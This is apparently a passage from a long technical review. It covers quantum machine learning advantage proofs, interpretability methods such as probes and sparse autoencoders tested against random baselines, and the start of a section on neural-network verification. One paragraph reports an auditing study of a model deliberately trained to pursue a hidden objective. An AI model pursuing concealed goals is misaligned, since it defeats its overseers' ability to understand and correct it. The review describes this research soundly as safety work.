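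Marco Cerezo of Los Alamos National Laboratory and his colleagues argued in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* (2023) that the same confinement often makes a circuit easy to simulate. If a circuit of 100 qubits acts within a space of 100² dimensions, a classical computer can follow it with about 10,000 numbers instead of 10³⁰. They checked the known trainable designs case by case and found classical simulations for many of them, though some of these simulations first need a batch of measurements from a quantum computer. This pattern among known designs doesn't prove that every trainable circuit is easy to simulate.

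Bermejo, Cerezo and colleagues applied the argument to quantum convolutional neural networks, until then a favourite example of a trainable design. As Kerenidis summarizes their result, these circuits, when started at random, can use only information visible in a few qubits at a time, which a classical computer can process too. The circuits had scored well because researchers had tested them on "locally easy" datasets, where that information is enough to find the right label.

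Kerenidis, who co-invented the quantum recommendation algorithm and now has a quantum company, proposes a circuit meant to be both trainable and hard to simulate. It moves k particles among n positions. The variance of the slope is about k³/n⁵. The best known classical method for sampling the circuit's output takes time exponential in k. At k = 100, drawing one sample this way takes about 10¹⁵ operations.

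Slopes that shrink only polynomially can still take a long time to measure. With k = 100 and n = 400, and ignoring constant factors, the variance is about one in ten million, so each circuit needs about ten million runs. One training step uses 160,000 different circuits and would take about 19 days at a million runs per second. Kerenidis also notes that classical computers can calculate training signals that involve a fixed number of particles at a time, and the signal he proves trainable involves two. The case for a quantum advantage therefore depends on sampling from the finished model. Kerenidis adds that only tests on real data and hardware can show whether such models are useful.

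### Replacing the circuit instead of simulating it

A classical program can compete with a quantum model without simulating its circuit. The one-qubit model's output, cos(x + θ), equals cos θ · cos x − sin θ · sin x, which is a weighted sum of two fixed waves, cos x and sin x. A classical program can fit the two weights directly, and researchers call such a program a surrogate. Larger circuits also produce weighted sums of waves, and the way a circuit encodes its data determines which waves are available.

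*Towards Surrogate Based Dequantization of Quantum Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Grasa, Jerbi and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to quantum Q-learning. In Q-learning, a program learns to estimate the long-term reward of each action in each situation and picks the action with the highest estimate. The quantum version makes these estimates with a variational circuit, while the surrogate uses a kernel, a formula for the similarity of two inputs, chosen so that it can express every function the circuit can. The surrogate repeatedly updates its estimate for each action, using the action's immediate reward plus the best estimate for the situation that follows.

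They proved that, under certain conditions, the surrogate uses polynomial time and data to find a policy within ε of the best one that quantum Q-learning could achieve. This standard is demanding because a real quantum program might never find its best policy. But the proof assumes that the learner can draw situations and actions uniformly at random, as if from a large store of past experience, while a real learner mostly encounters the situations its own choices lead to.

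Besides its technical assumptions, the proof has three main conditions. The kernel must be dominated by a few patterns, the reward estimates made during learning must line up with those patterns, and a classical computer must be able to evaluate the kernel quickly. Quantum Q-learning has no exponential advantage if these conditions and assumptions all hold. Otherwise the question is open, although Rodriguez-Grasa and colleagues suggest trying the surrogate anyway.

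### A proof about memory

Claims based on proofs returned in April 2026 with *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, by a group from Google, Caltech, MIT and the company Oratomic. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) proved that a small quantum computer can solve some learning problems that any classical machine would need exponentially more memory to solve. Tang's methods don't contradict this, because they need trees that hold the entire dataset.

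The quantum computer doesn't store the dataset either, and it doesn't use a QRAM. Samples arrive one at a time, and the computer discards each one after using it once. Suppose the data is a list of N yes-or-no answers, and each sample gives a random position and the answer there. The aim is to build an operation that flips the sign of the amplitude at every "yes" position. Many quantum algorithms read their input through an operation of this kind.

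For each "yes" sample, the computer rotates the phase of that position's amplitude by 180 × N/M degrees, where N is the number of positions and M is the total number of samples. With a thousand positions and a million samples, each rotation is 0.18 degrees. Each "yes" position comes up about a thousand times, so its rotations add up to about 180 degrees, which is a sign flip. The counts vary by about 3 percent, leaving phase errors of about 6 degrees. These errors are random and partly cancel on average, so the overall error shrinks in proportion to N/M. Each rotation here affects only its own position, whereas random rotations in general can interfere with one another and produce an error of about N²/M.

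The finished operation can be used for only one query, so each query needs fresh samples. If an algorithm makes Q queries and can tolerate a total error of ε, each query must have an error of at most ε/Q, which takes about NQ/ε samples. All Q queries together take about NQ²/ε samples, and Zhao and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this in general. Grover's algorithm searches N boxes with √N queries, so on a stream it would need about N² samples, while a classical program could find the prize with little more than N.

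A memory advantage requires a quantum algorithm whose speedup in queries is better than quadratic. Suppose a classical computer must gather C bits of information to solve a problem, and the stream scatters each useful piece across successive blocks of N samples. A machine with S bits of memory can carry at most S bits from one block to the next. M samples contain about M/N boundaries between blocks, so S × M/N must be at least C. If the machine gets the same NQ² samples as the quantum computer, it needs at least C/Q² bits of memory.

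The gap is largest for extensions of Forrelation, the task of deciding whether one list resembles the Fourier transform of another. Aaronson and Ambainis had used this comparison to show that an exponential speedup was still possible after a classical algorithm matched the quantum one for clustering. For some versions, Q is a constant and C is almost N. Zhao and colleagues then encoded the quantum circuit for this problem in a set of linear equations, much as Harrow and colleagues had done for HHL.

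### The theorem on linear equations

The theorem concerns a system Ax = b with N equations. The matrix A is symmetric and scaled so that its largest singular value is 1. Its sparsity and condition number are at most a power of log N. Each sample reveals one random non-zero entry of A and one random entry of b, along with their positions. Samples may be correlated, within a limit R on how often the stream repeats itself. The task is to estimate

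xᵀCx / (‖x‖² ‖C‖),

where C is a symmetric matrix that a quantum computer can measure efficiently and ‖C‖ is its largest singular value. In a power grid, for example, x could be the currents, and the estimate could show what share of the heat comes from certain components.

Given RN times some power of log N samples, a quantum computer whose size is a power of log N can do this with high probability and an error of 1 over a power of log N. With the same samples, a classical machine whose size grows more slowly than N^(1−ζ), for any constant ζ above zero, reaches even a sufficiently small constant error with probability at most ½ plus an amount that shrinks faster than any power of 1/N.

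The classical half of the theorem doesn't rely on any unproved assumption about which problems are hard, and holds even if the classical machine has unlimited computing time. HHL's advantage, by contrast, depends on the belief that classical computers can't simulate quantum ones efficiently. Zhao and colleagues proved similar theorems for classification and principal component analysis.

The advantage disappears if the classical machine has enough memory to hold the data. Both computers then take time roughly proportional to N, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the classical one may be faster in practice because its basic operations are faster. But if the equations keep changing while the quantity of interest stays about the same, a classical machine below the size limit takes longer because it needs more samples than any fixed power of N.

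A number of samples that grows as "a power of log N" can still be enormous. The proved bound contains s⁵κ²/ε², where s is the sparsity and κ the condition number. For a million equations with s = 10, κ = 100, ε = 0.01 and a 10 percent chance of failure, the bound is about 4 × 10²² samples, even leaving out its constant factor and an eighth power of a logarithm. At a billion samples per second, that would take over a million years. The matrix has at most ten million non-zero entries, few enough to store on a phone. The bound is an upper limit, and like the early bounds for Tang's algorithm, it may be far too pessimistic.

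### Film reviews and blood cells

Zhao and colleagues also estimated the memory savings on real data. One task was to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. Another was to distinguish types of blood cell by their gene activity, using RNA measurements from about 68,000 cells. They also looked for the strongest pattern in each dataset.

They compared the quantum method with three kinds of rival. Classical programs that store the whole dataset and quantum programs that use a QRAM both need at least one unit of memory for every non-zero entry. Streaming programs, which discard each sample after using it, store only one weight per feature, such as a word or a gene. Streaming programs can save more memory by feature hashing, but this lowers accuracy because it merges features at random, so that "terrible" and "camera", for example, share a weight.

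By their count, the quantum method used fewer than 60 logical qubits. Storing the dataset took about a million times as much memory, and streaming programs of the same accuracy took about ten thousand times as much. More sophisticated streaming programs, which keep separate weights for the most informative features, didn't change the overall result. The better of the two raised accuracy on the film reviews by up to 6.9 percentage points at medium sizes, but by no more than 0.2 points at the largest.

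Zhao and colleagues did not run the quantum algorithm or simulate its full circuit. They calculated the exact solution on a classical computer and credited it to the quantum method, which provably reaches that solution with enough samples. They also gave the main streaming baselines exact solutions, so the accuracy comparison is fair, but it ignores the number of samples.

That omission favours the quantum method. The streaming programs came close to their final accuracy within tens of passes through the data. Zhao and colleagues mention a rough figure of 100 million passes for the quantum method if the typical review lies very close to the boundary between the classes. They consider such estimates unreliable, since a correct label may not need a precise calculation, and they limit their claim to memory. The qubit count also covers only one prediction at a time. The computer in these tests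 would have to start again with fresh samples to label a second review. The paper includes a way to extract a reusable classical model, but the tests didn't use it.

The comparison also counts one logical qubit as equal to one stored number, but a logical qubit is an error-corrected qubit made from many physical ones. In a sceptical commentary on the result, *Quantum Computers Could Revolutionize AI. Really*, amithagar estimates that 60 logical qubits would require hundreds of thousands of physical qubits on current designs. In a further test on drug discovery, each chemical compound had 100,000 features. A streaming program can store 100,000 weights in less than a megabyte. The number of weights is about 2,000 times the number of qubits, so the saving on this dataset is closer to three orders of magnitude than to four.

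### When the conditions hold

Saving memory has little practical value on datasets of this size, but it would matter for a data stream too large to store. In Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, Zhao gives the example of the Large Hadron Collider, which keeps perhaps one in 100,000 of the events it produces. But the quantum method relies on seeing the same entries many times, as in the example where each position came up a thousand times. The theorem would apply to a stream of events that each happen once only if they shared some stable underlying table of data. If the samples instead come from a stored file, someone already has the memory that the quantum computer is meant to save.

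The same post claims that 300 logical qubits could outperform a classical machine built from every atom in the observable universe. Zhao adds that seeing this would also take "universe-scale datasets and processing time". The post notes that the results have no immediate use for large language models.

The data must also be sparse and well-conditioned. For classification, the conditioning requirement applies after adding a penalty on large weights, as in ridge regression, which makes it easier to meet than HHL's. But the item to classify must lie a reasonable distance from the boundary between the classes.

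The hardest inputs in the proof are artificial, as they were for HHL. Zhao and colleagues reply that their quantum algorithm works on every dataset that meets the conditions, so a classical algorithm must also handle the artificial ones to match it. This is correct, but a company that wants to classify film reviews only needs an algorithm that works on film reviews. The theorem doesn't rule out a small classical program that does well on reviews and fails on encoded quantum circuits. Zhao and colleagues left comparisons with programs tailored to particular datasets to later work.

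Bouland, Ding and Jain (2026) point out a more technical limit in *Exponential quantum space advantage in random data streams*: the samples in Zhao and colleagues' model are neither independent nor in uniformly random order. The proof of classical hardness uses blocks of samples with a special structure. The order can determine whether an advantage exists. For a problem about dividing the points of a network into two groups, other researchers had proved an exponential quantum advantage in memory when an adversary chooses the order of the stream, but that advantage disappears when the order is random.

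Other experts have accepted the main result. Kerenidis cites it as establishing a concrete quantum advantage for machine learning on classical data. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it might extend to recommendation systems, where quantum computers keep a polynomial speedup. But their method would need that speedup to be better than quadratic, and the lower bound that Mande and Shao proved for recommendations is only quadratic in ‖A‖.

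### What random inputs rule out

In November 2026, PSI announced that its AI system had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits quantum speedups in the number of queries. The conjecture is about polynomials. If a quantum algorithm makes T queries to its input, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits of degree at most 2T. A bit's influence is how much this probability changes, on average, when the bit flips. Under the conjecture, if the probability varies substantially from input to input, at least one bit must have an influence of at least 1 over a fixed power of the degree d. According to Aaronson, PSI's proof gives a lower bound of about 1/d⁶.

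A classical computer can use this to imitate the quantum algorithm. It reads the most influential bit, substitutes its value into the polynomial, and repeats this with the remaining bits until none has much influence. The polynomial is then almost constant, so the computer can estimate how likely the quantum algorithm is to answer "yes". For most inputs, the number of bits it reads is at most a fixed power of T.

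Two examples show why the conjecture needs its conditions. The average of a million random bits is a polynomial of degree 1, and each bit has an influence of only one in a million. But the average is almost always close to ½, so a classical computer can estimate it without reading any of the bits. The second example is parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Parity varies as much as possible, and every bit has the greatest possible influence on it. Its polynomial has degree one million, so a quantum algorithm needs at least half a million queries to compute it.

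The theorem rules out exponential savings in queries for yes-or-no questions on most uniformly random inputs. Aaronson writes that most experts didn't expect such savings to exist. The polynomial savings it permits can still be large. For an algorithm with ten quantum queries, d can be 20, and 20⁶ is 64 million, so the proved bound allows a classical computer tens of millions of reads. The theorem also limits only the number of reads, and Swayne (2026) explains in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that it sets no general limit on total computing time. The classical algorithm that imitates the quantum one may take a very long time to work out which bit to read next.

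Forrelation remains hard for classical computers because its difficult inputs are not uniformly random. Two lists chosen independently at random almost never resemble each other's Fourier transforms, so a program that always answers "no" is right on most inputs. Quantum computers have an advantage in recognizing the rare pairs that do resemble each other's transforms. Zhao and colleagues' theorem, which builds on this task, is therefore consistent with PSI's.

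Bouland and colleagues proved that the exponential quantum advantage Yamakawa and Zhandry found for a search problem on random inputs extends to memory. In this problem, a random function marks each possible symbol at each of n positions as allowed or forbidden, and the task is to find a valid string from an error-correcting code in which every symbol is allowed. The function's values arrive one at a time in uniformly random order. A quantum computer needs a number of qubits that grows as a power of n, while any classical program that sees the stream once needs a number of bits that grows exponentially with some power of n. GPT-6 Astra supplied the first sketch of the proof of the classical memory requirement. The problem comes from coding theory, and no one has yet proved a comparable advantage for a practical learning task on a randomly ordered stream.

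## 2018 to 2026: interpretability methods tested against simple and random baselines

Popular quantum models often scored just as well after Bowles and colleagues removed entanglement. Interpretability researchers have run similar tests on their own methods since 2018. They need these tests because nobody has a list of the concepts a neural network uses, so an explanation can look convincing but have little to do with the network.

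### Scrambled networks and random labels

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its answer. If a network labels a photograph "bird", a map that highlights the bird can seem right without explaining the label, since a program that simply traces outlines would highlight the bird too, without using the network.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps reflect what a network has learned. The researchers took trained image classifiers and replaced their weights, the numbers a network learns in training, with random ones, layer by layer from the output end. A scrambled network can't recognize birds, so a map that reflects what the network learned should change. Some kinds of map did, but others, including those from a popular method called guided backpropagation, hardly changed even when the upper layers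 were random. In a second test, the researchers trained a network on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorize its training images but can't learn what a bird looks like.

The first test separates the effect of the learned weights from the effects of the image and the network's design. The second compares two trained networks, so it separates the effect of a real relationship between images and labels from the effect of training itself.

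Probes have a different weakness. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a language model's activations to detect a concept, such as whether a word is a noun. If it succeeds, the activations may already encode which words are nouns, or the probe may have learned to identify nouns from its training examples.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict it. "Dog" might be in class 7 and "run" in class 2 wherever they occur. The language model can't have learned labels that were invented afterwards, so a probe can get them right only by memorizing. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. A probe that scores 94 percent on the real task and 70 percent on the random one therefore gives better evidence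 about the language model than one that scores 95 and 90. They found that probes with an extra layer of neurons were often good at memorizing random labels, and that simple linear probes were more selective.

A selective probe shows that the information is present and easy to extract. It doesn't show that the language model uses it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe can find only a concept that someone has already thought of and labelled, so researchers developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find concepts without labels. Single neurons often seem to respond to several unrelated things, although one researcher argued in 2026 that most neurons are understandable. The usual explanation for these mixed responses is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. In this view, each concept is a direction, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons, and only a few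 concepts are active at a time.

An SAE is a small network that rewrites another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Let x be the list of activations at one layer. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, calculates how strongly each feature is active:

z = f(Wx + b)

W and b are learned numbers, and in the original design f replaces negative values with zero. The second half, the decoder, gives each feature a direction d and adds the directions up in proportion to their strengths:

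x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c

Here c is another list of learned numbers. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term measures how badly the SAE reconstructs x. The second penalizes feature activity, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose x is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild x exactly from 3 units of the first direction and 4 of the second, or from 5 units of the third. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 using two features and 0.5 using one, so training favours the single feature. Some newer designs drop the penalty and limit the number of active features instead.

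The loss doesn't directly reward features that people can understand, but SAE researchers assume that good reconstruction from few features will lead to understandable ones. To find out what a feature stands for, they usually collect passages that activate it and ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common.

Early results with sparse autoencoders were encouraging. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) stated its central claim in its title. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) recounts that the first studies of small models found features for DNA sequences and legal terms, and that researchers then applied the method to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and amplifying it made the model mention the bridge in unrelated conversations.

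Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, recalls that many people saw SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that relies on an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what a model computes.

### Features found in an untrained network

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied Adebayo and colleagues' first test to SAEs. The team trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights.

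They then scored 100 features from each SAE. A language model wrote a description of each feature from passages that activated it. It then saw passages with certain words marked and used the description to judge whether those words activated the feature. The scores of the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest Pythia model, but the random versions scored lower for the smallest. The latter result agrees with an earlier study in which such scores distinguished trained from random one-layer models.

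Heap and colleagues also ran a control that replaced each input word's representation with fresh noise every time the word occurred, and the scores fell to about chance. This suggests that the random networks did so well because, although they have learned no English, they still start from the same representation each time a word occurs. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "small", and a language model can describe it. One feature from a random network responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark.

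To test this explanation, they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, while in the random ones, features mostly stayed tied to one word or a few. Some features of the trained models responded to many different words and still had accurate descriptions, and the random models had few such features. So the SAEs picked up something the Pythia models had learned, but the average description score didn't show it.

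The paper's original title was *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The newer title describes a failure of the metrics, which fits the evidence better. Heap and colleagues write that they don't claim SAEs fail to capture what a trained model has learned.

### 113 detection tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on SAE features with probes on raw activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines or AI-written text, and ran the examples through Google's Gemma-2-9B model. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on them. They reasoned that if a few features captured the right concept, a probe restricted to those features should need less data and make fewer mistakes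 in unfamiliar situations.

They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

With many SAE probes and 113 tasks, some SAE probe will often score best by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose the method for each task by its performance on validation data, and only then measured its AUC on separate test data. They did this first with five ordinary methods, then with SAE probes added. When data was plentiful, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC was slightly lower than with the ordinary methods alone.

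The researchers then made the tasks harder. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement at any setting. (With flipped labels, validation data is unreliable, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, the standard linear probe.)

On eight tasks they also changed the kind of text between training and testing, and SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on the French translation, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Nothing in the feature's description, "mentions of living rooms", indicated this.

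The team used the layer where the ordinary methods worked best, which gave those methods a small advantage. It also chose which SAEs to use by their average performance on the test data, which slightly favored the SAEs.

These results contradicted an earlier report by Anthropic researchers, who found that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that the earlier report used only one dataset and that its baseline may have been weak. The report's SAE probe used each feature's highest activation in the text. Its ordinary probe used the highest value of each raw activation, which works poorly because a single raw activation usually has no clear meaning.

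Kantamneni and colleagues showed that the choice of baseline matters. When SAE probes and ordinary probes both read only the last word of a text, the SAE probes won on 2.2 percent of datasets. When only the SAE probes could read the whole text, they won on 19.6 percent. When the ordinary probes could also read the whole text, using a method suited to raw activations, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7 percent. Kerenidis and Prakash's comparison had a similar flaw, because the classical methods had a harder task.

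The team had hoped that SAEs would beat the baselines. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says that "we were initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" and that the improvements disappeared each time the team looked hard for a strong baseline.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result on a safety task: detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in March 2025 that linear probes did better than SAEs and used little compute. Because of this and parallel work, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

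### Steering and a bag of words

Researchers also use SAEs to steer a model toward a concept, as Anthropic did with the Golden Gate Bridge. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods for detecting concepts and steering a model to write about them. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models, and another language model wrote 144 labelled training examples per concept.

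To judge steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read as fluent English. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, and any rating of 0 makes the score 0. A method therefore can't score well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" over and over.

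| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The difference in means is a very simple method. It takes the average activations for text with the concept and subtracts the average for text without it. The resulting direction can be used for detection and steering, and it beat SAEs at both.

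Inaccurate feature descriptions caused most of the gap in detection between the plain SAE and the other methods. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatic descriptions of the SAE's features and gave labelled examples only to the other methods. If a description was wrong, those methods learned the described concept from the examples, while the SAE used a feature for something else. When the researchers used the labelled examples to choose a better feature, the SAE's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917.

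Even then, the SAE scored below the difference in means, which needs only the same labelled examples. It barely beat a classifier that uses word counts and no information from inside the model. For many of these concepts, the words alone are evidently enough to find the right answer, so a high score is weak evidence that a method can read a model's internal state.

Choosing a better feature for detection didn't improve steering at all. The linear probe had one of the best detection scores but one of the worst steering scores, so a direction that detects a concept doesn't necessarily produce it when used for steering.

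In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs. They relabelled SAE features using Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". A feature that was active mainly in posts with a certain tag got that tag as its label. On several of the 11 sites they used, the relabelled features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting remained better.

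This shows that some SAE features steer much better than the AxBench average, but not that SAEs match LoRA on equal terms. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches from each site, after removing rare tags and features they expected to steer poorly, based on a separate test. They compared these with AxBench's published LoRA score, an average over AxBench's own concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, so the new concepts were probably easier. When they steered with 100 randomly chosen features under the original labels, they got about the same result as Wu and colleagues.

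Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used a single steering strength for all features, and they count choosing a strength for each feature among their improvements. But Wu and colleagues state that they chose the strength separately for each concept. Better selection and labelling of features is therefore a more likely cause of the improvement. In one comparison, the selected features steered better than random ones even under their original labels.

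Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a hard baseline to beat because developers train models to follow instructions. They describe steering with features as "*controlled* damage". Wu and colleagues point out that users can get around prompts and finetuning, but their benchmark didn't include users trying to do so.

### Dictionaries with random parts

In 2026 Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the SAE, rather than the language model as Heap and colleagues had. They began with artificial data for which they knew the right answer. They made each data point by adding up about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They trained four SAE designs on this data, each with exactly one dictionary entry per direction.

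When all the features were equally common, three of the designs accounted for about 67 percent of the variation in the data but found almost none of the true features. One of them found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, which keeps a fixed number of features for each data point, found 99.9 percent. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, all four designs accounted for 71 percent of the variation. The fourth found 43 percent of the true features, and the others found between 7 and 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones.

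So an SAE can reconstruct data fairly well from the wrong features. The bias towards common features is a problem if we want a complete list of features, since a concept that matters for safety could well be rare. But real activations aren't sums of independent random directions, and the fourth design had no such advantage on real data.

For the tests on real data, they used Gemma-2-2B. Each dictionary had 73,728 features for 2,304 activations, with about 160 features active at a time. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. One had random feature directions that never changed, another had a random encoder that never changed, and in the third, the directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points. These are the results for one SAE design:

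| | Variation explained | Detection with one feature | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing test checks whether a method can change one fact in a model without changing others. For example, an edit should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

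The abstract states that the restricted versions "match" fully trained SAEs, with scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for detection and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the 0.69 comes from the version with fixed directions and the 0.73 from the version with limited movement, and neither version matched the trained SAE on both tests. In an appendix, Korznikov and colleagues report that across models and layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detection, 20 of 30 on editing, and all 30 on variation explained.

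The editing score is also about 0.5 for an edit that does nothing, because it averages whether the intended fact changed and whether the others stayed the same. In one run on a Llama model, a restricted SAE explained none of the variation and detected concepts no better than chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. When gains are measured from 0.5, the version with fixed random directions in the table achieves only about a quarter of the trained SAE's gain.

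The version with limited movement does much better, but its features are only partly random because they can still learn a good deal. Their directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Within this limit, a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its start, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Under a stricter limit of 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.3, the scores fell to 0.64 for detection and 0.68 for editing.

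The most damaging result is in concept detection, where the best single feature identified concepts with 69 percent accuracy even when the directions were random, and the trained SAE was only three points more accurate. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. They describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs". They recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train the three restricted versions for comparison.

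### Known concepts and unknown ones

The 2025 tests undermined the claim that SAEs are the better tool for detecting or steering concepts people can already name and illustrate with examples. Defenders reply that this was never the main purpose of SAEs.

Marks argued in comments on the DeepMind post that even a perfect SAE might not beat an ordinary probe at such tasks. Marks thought these experiments test whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few human concepts, and saw no strong reason to expect that they would. Another commenter pointed out that an SAE loses some of the information in the activations, so a probe on its features has less information to use. The model's concept of harm may also differ slightly from the benchmark's. A feature that captured the model's concept exactly would then lose points on the benchmark, even though interpretability researchers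 should want to find it.

A DeepMind researcher replied that a result slightly below the probes would have been acceptable, but that the size of the gap suggested the SAEs hadn't found the right concepts. The team's other reasons were that SAEs had failed at several other tasks, including making models forget selected knowledge, and that researchers kept finding technical problems such as missing features. The researcher added that if SAEs were so good, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases".

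Better SAEs might close some of the gap. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024 and saw a slight improvement over time, but it wasn't statistically significant. There is stronger evidence that better feature labels help. Jørgensen and Hansen got large gains by matching features to concepts more carefully, and so did AxBench.

Marks sees most of the value of interpretability in another kind of problem, where people know what they want to remove from a model but have no data that isolates it. In one experiment, a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies relied partly on gender. Marks and colleagues used SAE features to remove that influence without any gender labels. Later, the simple method of deleting gendered words from the text also did well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed, but still thinks almost no other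 kind of method could solve harder versions of the problem.

Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams of auditors to identify it. Three succeeded, using SAEs along with searches of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour. But Marks, one of the researchers who ran the exercise, says that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning, was also a good way to solve it. So it isn't clear that the auditors needed SAEs, even though they found them useful.

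In a December 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, DeepMind's team argued more generally that researchers should choose problems that matter for safety, measure progress on concrete tasks and try simple methods first. Marks agrees that researchers should focus on applications but thinks they have often picked tasks where interpretability had little chance of helping.

Both sides see promise in using SAEs to discover things nobody thought to look for, but none of these studies tested that properly. Kantamneni and colleagues came closest, with two cases. In the first, an SAE feature for ungrammatical text led them to errors in a well-known grammar dataset. Labels from a panel of three language models later differed from the dataset's labels on about 25 percent of a sample. In the second, a feature for punctuation showed that the AI-written texts in another dataset tended to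 end with a period and the human ones with a space, so a classifier could often tell them apart by the last character alone.

Logistic regression could reveal both flaws too, and Kantamneni and colleagues treat this as evidence against SAEs. But they ran those checks after they had learned from the SAE features what to look for. In a fairer test, one group of researchers would use SAEs and another would use simple tools before anyone knew about the flaws, and the two groups' findings would then be compared.

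## 2017 to 2026: what verification guarantees cover

Sparse autoencoders lost much of their apparent advantage when researchers compared them with simpler methods. A correct proof doesn't depend on a baseline, so some researchers want to base AI safety on proofs about what a system will do. But people can mistakenly rely on a proof in cases it doesn't cover, as Domingos did with PSI's theorem about random inputs.

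A verifier is a program that tries to produce certificates for neural networks. The most common kind of certificate concerns small changes to an input. Suppose a network reads a list of numbers x and gives every possible answer a score, and answer c gets the highest score. A certificate for x at distance ε is a proof that

score of c on x′ > score of j on x′

for every other answer j and every input x′ whose entries each differ from those of x by at most ε. In other words, the network's answer stays the same for every input within distance ε of x.

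If x is a small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, it has 3,072 brightness values from 0 to 255. With ε set to 2, each value can take up to five levels, so the certificate covers as many as 5³⁰⁷² images, or about 10²¹⁴⁷, which is too many to test one at a time. The certificate can hold even when c is the wrong answer. For example, a network may label a cat as a dog in x and every nearby image, and a verifier can prove that it does.

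### Bounds on a two-neuron network

Many networks are built from a function called ReLU, where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. Take the tiny network

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

and suppose we want to prove that f is positive for every x from 0.9 to 1.1. The simplest method, interval bounds, replaces each number in the calculation with a range that must contain it. Here ReLU(x) lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Their difference is at least 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and at most 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, so f is positive on the whole range.

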